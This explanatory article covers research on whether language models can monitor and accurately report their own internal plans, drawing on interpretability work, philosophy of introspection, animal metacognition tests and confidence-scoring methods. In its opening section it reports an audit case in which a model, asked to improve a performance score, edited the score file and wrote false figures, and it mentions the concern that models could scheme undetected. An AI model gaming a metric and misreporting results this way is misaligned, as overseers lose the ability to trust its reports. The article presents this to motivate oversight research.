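# Testing whether AI systems accurately monitor their own internal planning

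## What it means for an AI system to monitor its own planning

Self-monitoring is an AI system's ability to detect what is happening in its own processing. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One of the harder questions is whether a model can detect and report its own plans, meaning words, answers or actions it has selected before any part of them appears in its output.

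The obvious way to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" is with "an accountant". English chooses between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, so a model that reliably writes "an" here has probably already picked the noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined the internals of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of openly available models. In the 14-billion-parameter version, they found an internal representation of "accountant" that pushed the model towards "an". *What's the plan?* (2026) extended the evidence for such planning to 23 open models.

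Suppose we ask the model whether it had already planned to write "accountant" when it wrote "an". It may well answer yes, and correctly. But it could infer that answer from the finished sentence, as any reader could, so a correct answer doesn't show that the answer depended on the plan.

Plans that a model never writes down matter to the people who oversee AI systems, because they mostly do so by reading what the systems write. Hanna and Ameisen argue for studying such plans partly because a model could scheme, that is, pursue a hidden aim, without alerting anyone who reads its output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from an audit of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and as it typed the false figures, an internal pattern associated with the word "manipulation"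 became active.

### Inside a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. It computes the scores in successive stages called layers, which pass along and add to a long list of numbers called activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares this list to a shared memory that holds little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer and yields the prediction of the next token by the last. The model works out anything about accountants between those two points, and a plan it hasn't written down can only be held in the activations there.

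Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read one piece of information from the activations, such as which noun is coming. They can test what that information does by intervening, for example through steering, which means adding a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the activations while the model runs and observing what changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), where he uses it to test what models can report about themselves.

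Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. This text is part of the model's output and should not be confused with the thinking itself. The model reads the text back as it continues and may depend on it heavily, but the text does not show the activations that produced each word.

Hanna and Ameisen define a latent plan as a representation in a model's activations that meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce some later word, which they call forward planning, and it must shape the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning. Their example "The capital of Texas is Austin" fails the second condition. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing later. But "is" would have come next whatever the capital,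 so the representation did not shape the words in between. A probe that can predict later output is not enough to show planning either. It could easily predict what comes next from a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though counting in twos takes no planning.

### Correctness, upcoming output and plan

One might want the model to report three things about the accountant sentence: how likely "accountant" is to be right, which word it will write after "an", and whether a representation of "accountant" made it write "an". The first concerns the correctness of an answer, the second concerns upcoming output, and the third concerns the plan behind that output. The literature does not clearly separate them. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Some researchers use the word for judgements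 of competence, others for little more than revising a draft.

There is little reason to expect that a model that does well on one of these questions will be reliable on the others. A model can be rightly confident in "accountant" because the question is easy, and it can name the coming word by working out how the sentence ends. It can do both without any information about what caused the "an".

People show the same split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2026) recounts a well-known study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects chose among products and then explained their preference by the quality of the one they had picked. The products were identical. What apparently drove the choice was where each product lay in relation to the rest. The subjects knew perfectly well what they had chosen and were wrong about why.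 (Wilson later restricted the lesson to unconscious causes, and granted that people do have special access to the conscious ones.)

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Some of the smaller Qwen-3 models represented the right noun but still wrote "a" instead of "an". On a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog". If such a model reported that it was planning to write "accountant", it would be right about its half-formed plan, but anyone who used the report to predict the article would wrongly expect "an".

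Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, discuss several seemingly similar judgements that people make about their own memory, including how easy something will be to learn, how well they have learnt it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall. These judgements do not correlate highly with one another, and Nelson and Narens suspect that they tap different aspects of memory. A single score for "self-knowledge" would hide these differences in a person, and probably in a model too.

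### Monitoring, control and self-simulation

Nelson and Narens also supplied the framework that most later work on metacognition uses. They divide cognition into an object-level, which carries out the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, stops or changes what the object-level does. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. The relation must be asymmetric, so two department heads who exchange information about each other's departments are not each other's meta-level.

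Inaccurate monitoring leads to poor control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get a perfect score, but they then recalled only 49 per cent of the items. Control can also happen without monitoring, and in language models this is easy to mistake for control guided by monitoring. A model that rewrites its answer when told to check again has changed its processing, but it may not have detected anything about its own state beforehand.

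Nelson and Narens propose treating a subject's introspective reports as data to be explained, an approach that carries over well to machines. They compare it to the way a student of optics examines a telescope to learn where it shows things accurately and where it distorts them, rather than trusting it as an early astronomer did. A model's self-reports, meaning any statements it makes about its own states, plans or reasons, should initially be trusted no more than a human's introspective reports. Some will be confabulations, which are accounts that sound sincere but have no basis in what happened inside the model.

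In the current debate over language models, the close counterparts of the object-level and the meta-level are first-order and second-order processes. A first-order process works on the task, and a second-order process represents something about a first-order process, such as that an answer was a guess. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must show second-order processing. They argue that showing a report depends on activations is not enough, because everything a model does depends on activations. For example, a model uses its internal states to label a review as negative, but nobody calls that introspection.

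They also require privileged access, which is information about oneself that an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs lacks. Philosophers use the phrase a little differently, usually to mean that knowledge of one's own mind is unusually secure and that one gets it by a method nobody else can use. The comparison with an observer has the advantage that researchers can run it, by training a second model on the first one's behaviour and seeing which of them predicts the first one better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access so far as mixed.

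A model could do well in that comparison through self-simulation, which means answering a question about its own behavior by internally computing what it would say. Asked which noun it would write after "an", it runs the original task internally and reports the result. An outsider with a different network cannot copy this exactly, so Singh and colleagues grant that it meets the condition of privileged access. They deny that it is second-order, because the model has only done the original task again. Rerunning the task also produces the noun without showing whether the model had already planned it when it wrote "an".

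If the model instead writes its imagined answer into the chain of thought and copies it from there, it no longer has even privileged access, since anyone can read the chain of thought. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents a benchmark designed to exclude this written self-simulation. It defines introspection as unwritten reasoning over the model's own policy, meaning its tendencies to respond one way or another. This definition seems less demanding than the one Singh and colleagues use.

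### Lindsey's four criteria

The most widely discussed attempt to say when a report counts as introspective is Lindsey's. He requires four things of it.

A model's report about its internal state must be accurate. A model that claims to know a fact it does not know fails this requirement, and so would a model that reported it had been about to write "auditor" when its activations represented "accountant".

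A model's report about its planning must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the report would have been different too. Lindsey's example of a true but ungrounded report is a language model saying that it is based on the transformer, the standard design for such systems. The model says this because it was trained to, not because it inspected its architecture. The same would be true of a model that had learned from its training data that language models plan ahead, and said so about every sentence it wrote. Researchers can test whether a report is grounded by changing the state and checking whether the report changes. The experiments in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered activations while keeping the visible text the same, so that any change in the report had to come from the model's internal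 state.

Under the third criterion, internality, the influence must not pass through the model's own output. Researchers can steer a model so hard towards one concept that it keeps returning to it, and after a few sentences the model may remark on its obsession. That remark can be useful, but a reader of the same text would have noticed the repetition too. The question about "accountant" at the start of this discussion fails the same criterion, because the answer is already in the text by the time anyone asks. A fair test would have to ask about a plan before the text reveals it, and choose a plan that the text does not make obvious.

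Lindsey's last criterion, the hardest to pin down, is that the report must derive from a metacognitive representation, which is an internal representation of the state as the model's own. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever drives it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The report is accurate and grounded, and the influence stayed internal, but the model had not registered any fact about itself before it produced the word.

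Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate such representations directly. He asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, a question that the injected word does not itself answer. His best models detected and named the concept on about a fifth of trials. Singh and colleagues reply that a crude rule could detect the injection by printing "my activations were altered" whenever activation values exceed some threshold. Such a rule might be very reliable, but it would not be monitoring in Lindsey's sense. They seem right that accuracy alone cannot distinguish the rule from monitoring. The rule might still be useful to an overseer, though it would not reveal what the plan was.

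### Inner sense and inference

Part of this dispute is older than language models. The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense theories, which hold that people know their own minds through something like perception, using a faculty that scans their first-order mental states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) repeats two standard objections. The first is that introspection has no organ that converts mental states into signals, as the eye does with light. The second is that a mental state may depend partly on the subject's awareness of it, whereas a table does not depend on being seen.

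Peter Carruthers holds that we know our own thoughts through the same faculty we use to read other people's, by interpreting our behaviour, our circumstances and, above all, our inner speech. He exempts sensations and perceptions, which he thinks we access more directly. Alex Byrne, who reviewed Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2012, also thinks we infer our own beliefs, but from considering the world. To find out whether you believe that there will be a war, you consider whether there will be a war. Byrne puts this as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

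On Carruthers's view, a model that rereads its chain of thought and infers what it was doing is doing roughly what people do. On Byrne's, a model asked which noun it has settled on could legitimately answer "accountant" by thinking about who handles financial records. Neither account would satisfy someone who thinks introspection requires an inner sense. Singh and colleagues say that inner sense is their target and that the inferential standard is easier to meet. They add that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does and do not claim that models have an inner sense. Some of the disagreement in this field is therefore about which standard to use, and two groups can accept the same data and still differ on whether a model introspects.

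The choice of bar matters more for some reports than for others. Byrne's procedure works for reports of upcoming output, because thinking about the subject matter usually produces the word. It helps little with reports of plans, because facts about bookkeeping can't settle whether planning to write "accountant" caused the model to write "an". The kind of interpretation Carruthers describes can identify causes, and it may be reliable. Byrne points out that people could know their own minds through interpretation and still know them better than they know anyone else's. But a language model would have mostly text to interpret, which the overseer already has. If a plan has left no trace in the text, a report can tell the overseer something new only if it draws on the model's activations.

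An AI system may be able to monitor some of its plans but not others. Anthropic found that Claude could report on a small set of internal patterns, which account for less than a tenth of its internal activity, and had more trouble reporting the rest. The rhyme word that Claude picks before writing a line of verse is one of the patterns it could report.

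## How animals and people are tested

Psychologists had to deal with unreliable self-reports long before language models existed. People can be wrong when they say they have forgotten a picture, and monkeys can't say so at all. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore looked for behaviour that would reveal an animal's uncertainty, such as refusing a question, betting on an answer or checking before choosing.

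Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, lists what a test of this kind needs. The animal must perform a task that the researcher can score, and its performance must vary. It must also have a second behaviour, such as skipping a question, and the researcher must check that this behaviour correlates with performance. A student who skips the exam questions she would have got wrong meets these conditions. The check is most powerful when the researcher controls what the subject knows, for example by asking about something nobody has taught it.

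### The opt-out test

In an opt-out test, the researcher trains the subject on a task that is harder on some trials than on others, and rewards correct answers. The researcher then adds a safe option, which ends the trial with a smaller but certain reward. In some versions, the safe option brings no reward and only spares the subject the time-out that follows a mistake. If the safe reward is worth half the reward for a correct answer, the subject should choose the safe option whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, to maximize its reward.

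On some trials the researcher withholds the safe option, so the subject has to answer. These forced trials show how well the subject performs when it cannot choose which trials to answer.

A subject that monitors its own uncertainty should decline more often on hard trials than on easy ones. It should also be more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take, because it has avoided some of its likely errors. Crystal (2019) calls this accuracy divergence. The second prediction is the stricter test if the researcher compares trials of equal difficulty. An animal that had only learned to avoid tests after a long delay would decline more often when the delay was long, but among trials with the same delay, it would be no more accurate on those it chose than on those it was forced to take.

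One example is Robert Hampton's 2001 memory experiment, which Roberts, McMillan and colleagues describe in *Information Seeking in Animals*. Two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture on a screen, which then disappeared. After a delay, on a third of the trials, the monkey had to take a memory test by picking out the picture it had seen. On the other two thirds, before seeing the test pictures, it had to choose between two symbols, one that led to the test and one that ended the trial. A correct answer in the test earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while opting out earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

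In a hypothetical test, a monkey chooses between two pictures and remembers the right one on half of its trials. On forced trials it will be right whenever it remembers and half the time when it guesses, so it will score 75 per cent. If it declines every test for which it has forgotten the picture, it will score 100 per cent on the tests it takes. If it declines at random, it will score 75 per cent on both kinds of trial. If a longer delay means that the monkey remembers on only one trial in five, its forced score will fall to 60 per cent, but a monkey that monitors its memory perfectly will still score 100 per cent on the tests it chooses. For such a monkey, the gap between the forced and chosen scores should therefore widen as memory fades.

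Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. As the delay grew from 12.5 to 200 seconds, their overall accuracy fell, they opted out much more often, and the accuracy gap between chosen and forced tests grew. In some trials, Hampton showed no picture at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the test in the vast majority of these trials.

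The same pattern appears for a more abstract kind of memory. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys studied a list of images and then judged the order of two of them. They were most accurate when many images had come between the two, and they declined the test more often when few had. Again they did better on the tests they chose to take.

A failure on an opt-out test is harder to interpret than a success. In *Dolphins on the Witness Stand*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2003) distinguish how well a subject monitors its knowledge from how much its decision to answer depends on that monitoring. They can measure both in people by asking them to answer every memory question and rate their confidence, and by also letting them choose which questions to answer. Someone might rate their confidence very accurately and still volunteer answers they thought were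 probably wrong. When an animal never opts out, researchers usually see only its decision to answer, so they cannot tell whether it failed to notice its uncertainty or noticed it and answered anyway.

### Cues, hesitation and default choices

A bottlenose dolphin was the first animal to take a test like this, in a 1995 study by David Smith and colleagues. It learned to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. Smith's team then gave it a third paddle that replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle for low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes.

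The dolphin clearly avoided difficult trials, but Hampton points out that it could have done so in several ways that involve no monitoring. Difficulty depended on pitch in this experiment, so the dolphin may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom brought a reward. Hampton suggests repeating the test with a new range, such as 3,100 hertz against tones from 2,200 to 3,099 hertz. An animal that responds to its own uncertainty should avoid the hard tones immediately, whereas one that has learned about particular tones would have to learn which of the new ones to avoid.

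The dolphin also wavered on hard trials, but this doesn't prove that it knew it was unsure. An animal that doesn't know what to do will be slow to do anything, and it could learn that its own slowness tends to precede a bad result. Or the dolphin might have chosen the third paddle simply because the tone drew it strongly towards neither of the first two. Smith and colleagues' early work with monkeys, which compared the density of dots in boxes on a screen, is open to the same criticisms.

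Later experiments ruled out some of these explanations. In 1998 Smith and colleagues showed monkeys lists of four shapes and then asked whether a given shape had been on the list. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and these monkeys declined more tests on the middle ones. A shape's appearance didn't reveal its position in the list, so the monkeys couldn't have used it to judge how hard the test was. But the shape and the option to decline appeared together, so hesitation or competition could still explain the result. One of the two monkeys, Baker, also declined most often when the shape had not been on the list, although he was good at those trials. Hampton suspects that Baker may have been slow on them and used his slowness as a guide.

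Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on whether their answers were right. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory version, in which a monkey saw six pictures, picked out the one that reappeared among nine, and then touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors, even though they had not yet found out whether they were right. They could also transfer the betting from perception tests to this memory test, so they had not merely learned which pictures were difficult.

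When a monkey bets after answering, the bet cannot compete with the answer, but the monkey has already experienced its own hesitation. Kornell and colleagues found that slow answers were more often wrong and more often followed by low bets. A monkey could therefore have learned to bet low whenever it had been slow, and that rule would have transferred from one task to the next.

This is why it matters that Hampton's monkeys chose to take or decline the test before the test pictures appeared, when they had nothing to hesitate over and no competing answer to give. He also used new pictures every day. A monkey might still have noticed that it had been inattentive, perhaps from its posture, and declined for that reason. But this would explain the trials without a picture only if the appearance of a picture is what makes the monkey attentive. Hampton thinks introspection is the most likely remaining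 explanation, but he says so tentatively because he had considered only some of the alternatives.

Other researchers have tried to remove the influence of past rewards. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe experiments in which monkeys received their rewards and penalties only at the end of each batch of trials. This makes it hard for an animal to learn which stimuli to avoid, because it never finds out how it did on each one. Scientific American reported on a study that avoided training altogether. Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos watched 120 semi-wild rhesus monkeys look for food in tubes, and tested each monkey only once so that it had no series of rewarded trials to learn from. Half the monkeys had seen where the food went and half had not.

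Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple learning by association cannot fully explain what primates do in these tests. That seems fair for apes and macaques, because an associative account would need a different set of cues for each experiment. The conclusion is less secure for other animals. Pigeons in one study did no better on chosen tests than on forced ones when they had to choose before seeing the test, although later work with birds has been more encouraging. Rats in another study showed both predicted effects, but only three of the eight trained rats learned to opt out.

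### The first-order objection

Peter Carruthers also rejects the associative explanations, but he does not think the experiments show metacognition. He argued in 2008 that first-order beliefs and desires of varying strength are enough to explain the results. An animal that can barely tell two stimuli apart has only a weak belief about either, so neither answer attracts it much and the safe option looks better. The animal chooses the safe option because it is uncertain, but it does not have to represent its own uncertainty to do so.

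In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers proposes that an animal in Hampton's memory test could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen initially", where X is whatever a memory image shows. If no image comes to mind, the animal declines. An animal following this rule would opt out more often after long delays and be more accurate on the tests it chose to take. Yet the rule refers only to the screen, not to memory. A person using the same strategy might say "I took the test if I could remember the picture", but Carruthers argues that the strategy can work without that description.

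Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, give a similar account of tests of perception. An animal considering a difficult choice imagines making it, foresees a probable time-out, and opts out because that prospect is unpleasant. They regard this appraisal of risk as a judgement about the world.

The controls that count against learning by association are much weaker evidence against Carruthers's objection, because an animal that appraises risk could do so before the test appears, transfer the skill to a new task, and manage without immediate feedback. The objection requires a different kind of reply, and in *Metacognition is Prior*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) offer one based on capuchin monkeys. Capuchins easily learned to label boxes of dots as sparse, middling or dense. When the researchers replaced "middling" with a response that meant "uncertain",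 in an otherwise matched task, the capuchins almost never used it. Couchman and colleagues argue that if opting out took only first-order skills, capuchins should have managed it, because they have plenty of those skills.

Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might simply be less averse to risk. A capuchin that guesses between two answers is still rewarded half the time. Michael Beran and colleagues later gave capuchins a task with six possible answers, where guesses were rewarded less than a fifth of the time, and the capuchins began to opt out sensibly. Carruthers and Williams count this as confirmation. The result does weaken the argument from capuchins, since it shows the animals could opt out once guessing was rewarded rarely enough. But it also fits a metacognitive account in which capuchins had registered their uncertainty all along and had seen no reason to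 act on it. Subias and colleagues add that the capuchins still opted out fairly rarely, and consider the question unsettled for this species.

Carruthers proposed a gatekeeping mechanism to explain why animals look for more information when they can't decide. When an animal has two conflicting plans of nearly equal strength, the mechanism stops it from acting on the slightly stronger one and makes it search instead. Couchman and colleagues also argue that this mechanism is already second-order, because it assesses the output of first-order processes. Their argument comes closer than anything else in this debate to the monitoring of plans.

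Carruthers and Williams deny that this follows, because one process can monitor and control another without being about it. Attention, for example, controls perception, but nobody calls it metacognition. On their definition, the gatekeeper would be metacognitive only if it represented the plans as plans, registering something like "I have two plans and they conflict". It could do its job without this, just by comparing the plans' strengths. The experiments can't settle which definition to use, though they might one day show which kind of mechanism animals have.

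Carruthers had also predicted that people with a reduced ability to attribute mental states would perform normally on opt-out tasks but judge their own confidence poorly. In 2019 Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and two colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on those used with monkeys, and a task in which they stated their confidence. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence task. In both groups, the correlation between performance on the two tasks was close to zero.

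If both tasks drew on the same monitoring process, people who were good at one should have tended to be good at the other. Carruthers and Williams conclude that opting out is not metacognitive. They concede that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, one for opting out and one for reporting confidence, but see little reason to believe so. In either case, a subject that opts out well may still report its confidence inaccurately.

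### Confidence in the brain

An animal's behaviour does not show which signal it used, but recordings from its brain might. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort odours into two categories, and made some decisions harder by using odours closer to the boundary between them. They used standard models of decision-making to derive a measure of the quality of the evidence behind each decision, and from this predicted how a confidence signal should behave. The firing rates of many single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, closely matched the prediction.

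Because a rat's senses are noisy, the quality of its evidence can vary from trial to trial even when the odour mixture, and so the difficulty, stays the same. A rat that had learned only how often each odour led to a reward would be equally confident every time it smelled the same mixture. *behavior and modality general representation of confidence* reports that single neurons in this region encode confidence whether the rat decides by smell or by sound, which makes it less likely that they respond to features of particular smells.

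Later work showed that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to confidence-based behaviour in rats. Researchers measured the rats' confidence by how long they would wait for a reward after making a decision. When the researchers inactivated the region, waiting times no longer reflected confidence properly, but the decisions were as accurate as before.

Subias and colleagues describe similar results in monkeys. Disrupting part of the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired the monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy on the task. In one of these experiments, the monkeys relied on their reaction times to judge their confidence only while the region was disrupted. Critics had thought monkeys might be using this cue all along. The monkeys evidently can use it, but in that experiment they had a better basis for judging confidence when their brains were working normally.

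These findings make it hard to argue that confidence is just a by-product of learning about stimuli. Singh and colleagues think the animal debate advanced only when researchers combined behavioural and neural evidence, and they want the same for language models. Carruthers could still accept all of this evidence. If one part of the brain identifies an odour and another appraises the risk of acting on it, damage to the second would impair the appraisal but not the identification. The experiments show that the animal uses a distinct signal that tracks how reliable a decision is, but not that the signal represents the decision as the animal's own.

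The psychologist Josef Perner describes the remaining problem as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. Subias and colleagues report broad agreement that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, but no agreement on whether this involves awareness, or on whether a feeling of uncertainty without a concept of uncertainty counts as metacognition. Hampton (2019) now says that some monkey behavior appears to rest on introspection of private states, while Carruthers and Williams (2019) say that none of it needs to involve introspection.

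### Preparing for future needs

Unlike opt-out tests and wagers, which concern whether an answer is right, some experiments concern what an animal will do later. The researcher gives the animal a chance to do something now that will only be useful in the future, such as storing food (for a scrub jay) or selecting a tool (for an ape). *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), which adapts the animal tests to language models, cites Clayton and colleagues (2003) and Osvath and Osvath (2008) as examples. Ackerman takes such tests to measure whether an animal can predict its own behaviour and adjust what it does now accordingly.

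Tests in which an ape selects a tool for later use measure something closer to planning than opt-out tests do. The ape picks up the tool because of something it will do later, much as a language model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". But the ape could have a plan without monitoring it. Under Hampton's conditions, selecting the tool is the scored behaviour, and the test includes no second behaviour that would show whether the ape has registered its own plan.

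To test whether an ape knows its own plan for a tool, a researcher would have to offer it another choice before it used the tool, and make the reward depend on whether it had already decided how to use the tool, or on which use it had decided on. Apes sometimes check where a tool is or what it is like before they choose, as Subias and colleagues note. This checking is separate from using the tool, as the test requires, but it responds to a gap in what the ape knows about the tool, and an ape with no fixed plan might check just as carefully.

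An animal can also do well on an opt-out test without a specific plan. Hampton's monkeys accepted or declined the test before its pictures appeared, so they couldn't yet have planned where on the screen to reach, but they could still judge that they would probably succeed.

Roberts and colleagues recount how Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found evidence from caching that scrub jays remember what happened, where and when. People's memory for past events includes a conscious sense of having been there, but no behavioural test could reveal whether a jay's does, so Clayton and Dickinson called it "episodic-like" memory. Roberts and colleagues consider the label "metacognition-like" for the opt-out results, but wonder whether the term has any theoretical value or is "simply a semantic dodge", a doubt that would also apply to the term "plan-like".

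### What people can say about their own decisions

People can take opt-out tests and talk about them, so researchers can compare what they do with what they say. Estimates of how well people know their own minds vary widely. Roberts and colleagues write that people's stated confidence correlates highly with the accuracy of their memory and perception. Carruthers and Williams describe human metacognition as weakly accurate at best. They add that it develops late in childhood, varies between cultures and seems to depend partly on instruction.

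Part of the explanation may be that people often judge what they know from cues such as familiarity. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that judgements about one's own memory can depend on such cues, and Singh and colleagues cite him for the point that these judgements may look like introspection without involving any access to the memory itself. Familiarity is usually a good cue, because we tend to know something about a name that feels familiar, but it can mislead us, for example when we recognise a name and know nothing else about it.

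Researchers can design experiments that change how confident a subject is in a memory without changing how well the subject remembers. Beran and Friedlein, in *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, describe an experiment in which people studied words in larger or smaller type. People thought they had learned the words in large type better, but they recalled both equally well. Rhesus monkeys make a similar mistake. They placed higher bets on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, though the pictures' contrast did not affect how well they remembered them.

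Subias and colleagues treat the monkeys' mistake as evidence for metacognition, since it shows that confidence and memory are separate in monkeys too. The mistake is also a reason not to treat confidence as a direct measure of memory in either species, and it complicates the attempt to rule out every external cue in animal experiments. Subias and colleagues point out that if people rely on such cues to judge their own memory, an animal that relies on them may be doing something similar.

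Hampton distinguishes between two ways people can correctly judge what they know, only the first of which requires access to something private. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and nobody else can do that for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you'll probably consider how much psychology you know and how hard a six-year-old's questions are likely to be, which your friend could do about as well as you.

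In Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers' preferences, people explained their choice of a product by praising its quality, when its position had apparently decided the matter. Carruthers and Williams use the study to question what people say about opt-out tests. People who decline in these tests typically say they did so because they knew they were unsure. They may well have been unsure, and may even have been aware of it at the time, but the uncertainty could have made them decline by itself, without the awareness. Carruthers and Williams think that people interpret their own behaviour afterwards, correctly in this case, as they would interpret someone else's.

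The same argument applies to mental simulation. According to Carruthers and Williams, people who decide without reasoning in words represent the actions open to them, anticipate the outcomes and respond to how those outcomes feel. Someone might briefly imagine pressing a button, dislike the result and press another one, without noticing that she had imagined anything. If we then asked why she chose that button, "I wasn't sure" would be an honest and accurate answer, but it would leave out the action she had considered and rejected.

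Neither the memory judgements nor the shoppers' explanations show whether people can report their plans accurately. Nisbett and Wilson could tell that their subjects were wrong because the products were identical. To check a reported plan, a researcher would need some comparable way of knowing what the person intended, independent of what the person said and later did. Otherwise, a true report might look false because the person changed their mind after giving it.

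The timing of a judgement also matters. Subias and colleagues cite evidence that judgements before and after a test depend on different neural systems in people, and probably in monkeys. In one experiment, monkeys that could decline the test and look at the sample again were less accurate when they had to decide before seeing the test than when they could see it. Seeing the test can prompt a feeling of familiarity, whereas a monkey that judges in advance has to rely on what it is holding in mind. The same is true of anyone who is asked about a plan before carrying it out.

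## Confidence ratings and how they are scored

Researchers can ask a language model to rate its confidence as a number, whereas they have to infer a monkey's confidence from what it declines or bets on. Scoring the ratings is harder than collecting them, because they can be accurate on average without showing which answers are more likely to be correct.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

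A subject is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration error measures how far a subject departs from this. Researchers group the subject's answers by stated confidence, find the size of the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Overconfidence is a simpler measure that can be positive or negative. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models on command-line tasks, computes it as average confidence minus the success rate.

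The Brier score is calculated without grouping the answers. For each answer, let c be the confidence, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², so lower is better and 0 is perfect. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The subject's rating affects only the second term, which is zero when c equals p. If the chance of being right is 70 per cent, a rating of 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, and a rating of 90 per cent gives 0.25. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the Brier score as a training reward because the model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

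Suppose Ada and Ben each answer ten quiz questions and get seven right. Ada says she is 70 per cent sure of every answer. Her calibration error is zero, but her ratings don't help anyone find the three wrong answers. Ben says he is 95 per cent sure of each of his seven right answers and 90 per cent sure of each of his three wrong ones. His calibration error is very poor, at 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.31. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could accept his answers at 95 per cent, reject those at 90, and be right about all ten. Ada also has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.245, although Ben's ratings are far more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

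Real systems can behave like Ada. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a DeepSeek coding model's adjusted token probabilities had a calibration error of just 0.002 on Python tasks, but they separated its successes from its failures barely better than chance.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Unlike Ada, Ben has metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that his confidence separates his right answers from his wrong ones. The standard way to measure it comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. A type-1 judgement is about the world, such as whether a tone was high or low, and a type-2 judgement is about whether the type-1 judgement was correct.

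The type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers that have at least a certain confidence, say 80 per cent, against the share of wrong answers that have at least that much. Each confidence threshold gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an area of 1 means they separate them perfectly. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. All of Ada's pairs are ties, so her area is 0.5. In all of Ben's pairs the right answer has the higher rating, so his area is 1.

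A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy would be simpler, but it can mislead in two ways. It ignores the level of confidence, so Ben's correlation is perfect even though he is 90 per cent sure of answers that are all wrong. It can also make a subject appear to know more about itself than it does. Suppose Cleo answers ten easy-looking questions and ten hard-looking ones. She is 90 per cent sure of each easy-looking one and gets nine right, and she is 30 per cent sure of each hard-looking one and gets three right. The correlation between her confidence and her accuracy is 0.61, which seems high, but within each group she is equally confident whether she is right or wrong. Her confidence reflects only how hard the questions look, which anyone who read them could judge.

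| Subject | Correct | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under type-2 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.245 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 12 of 20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

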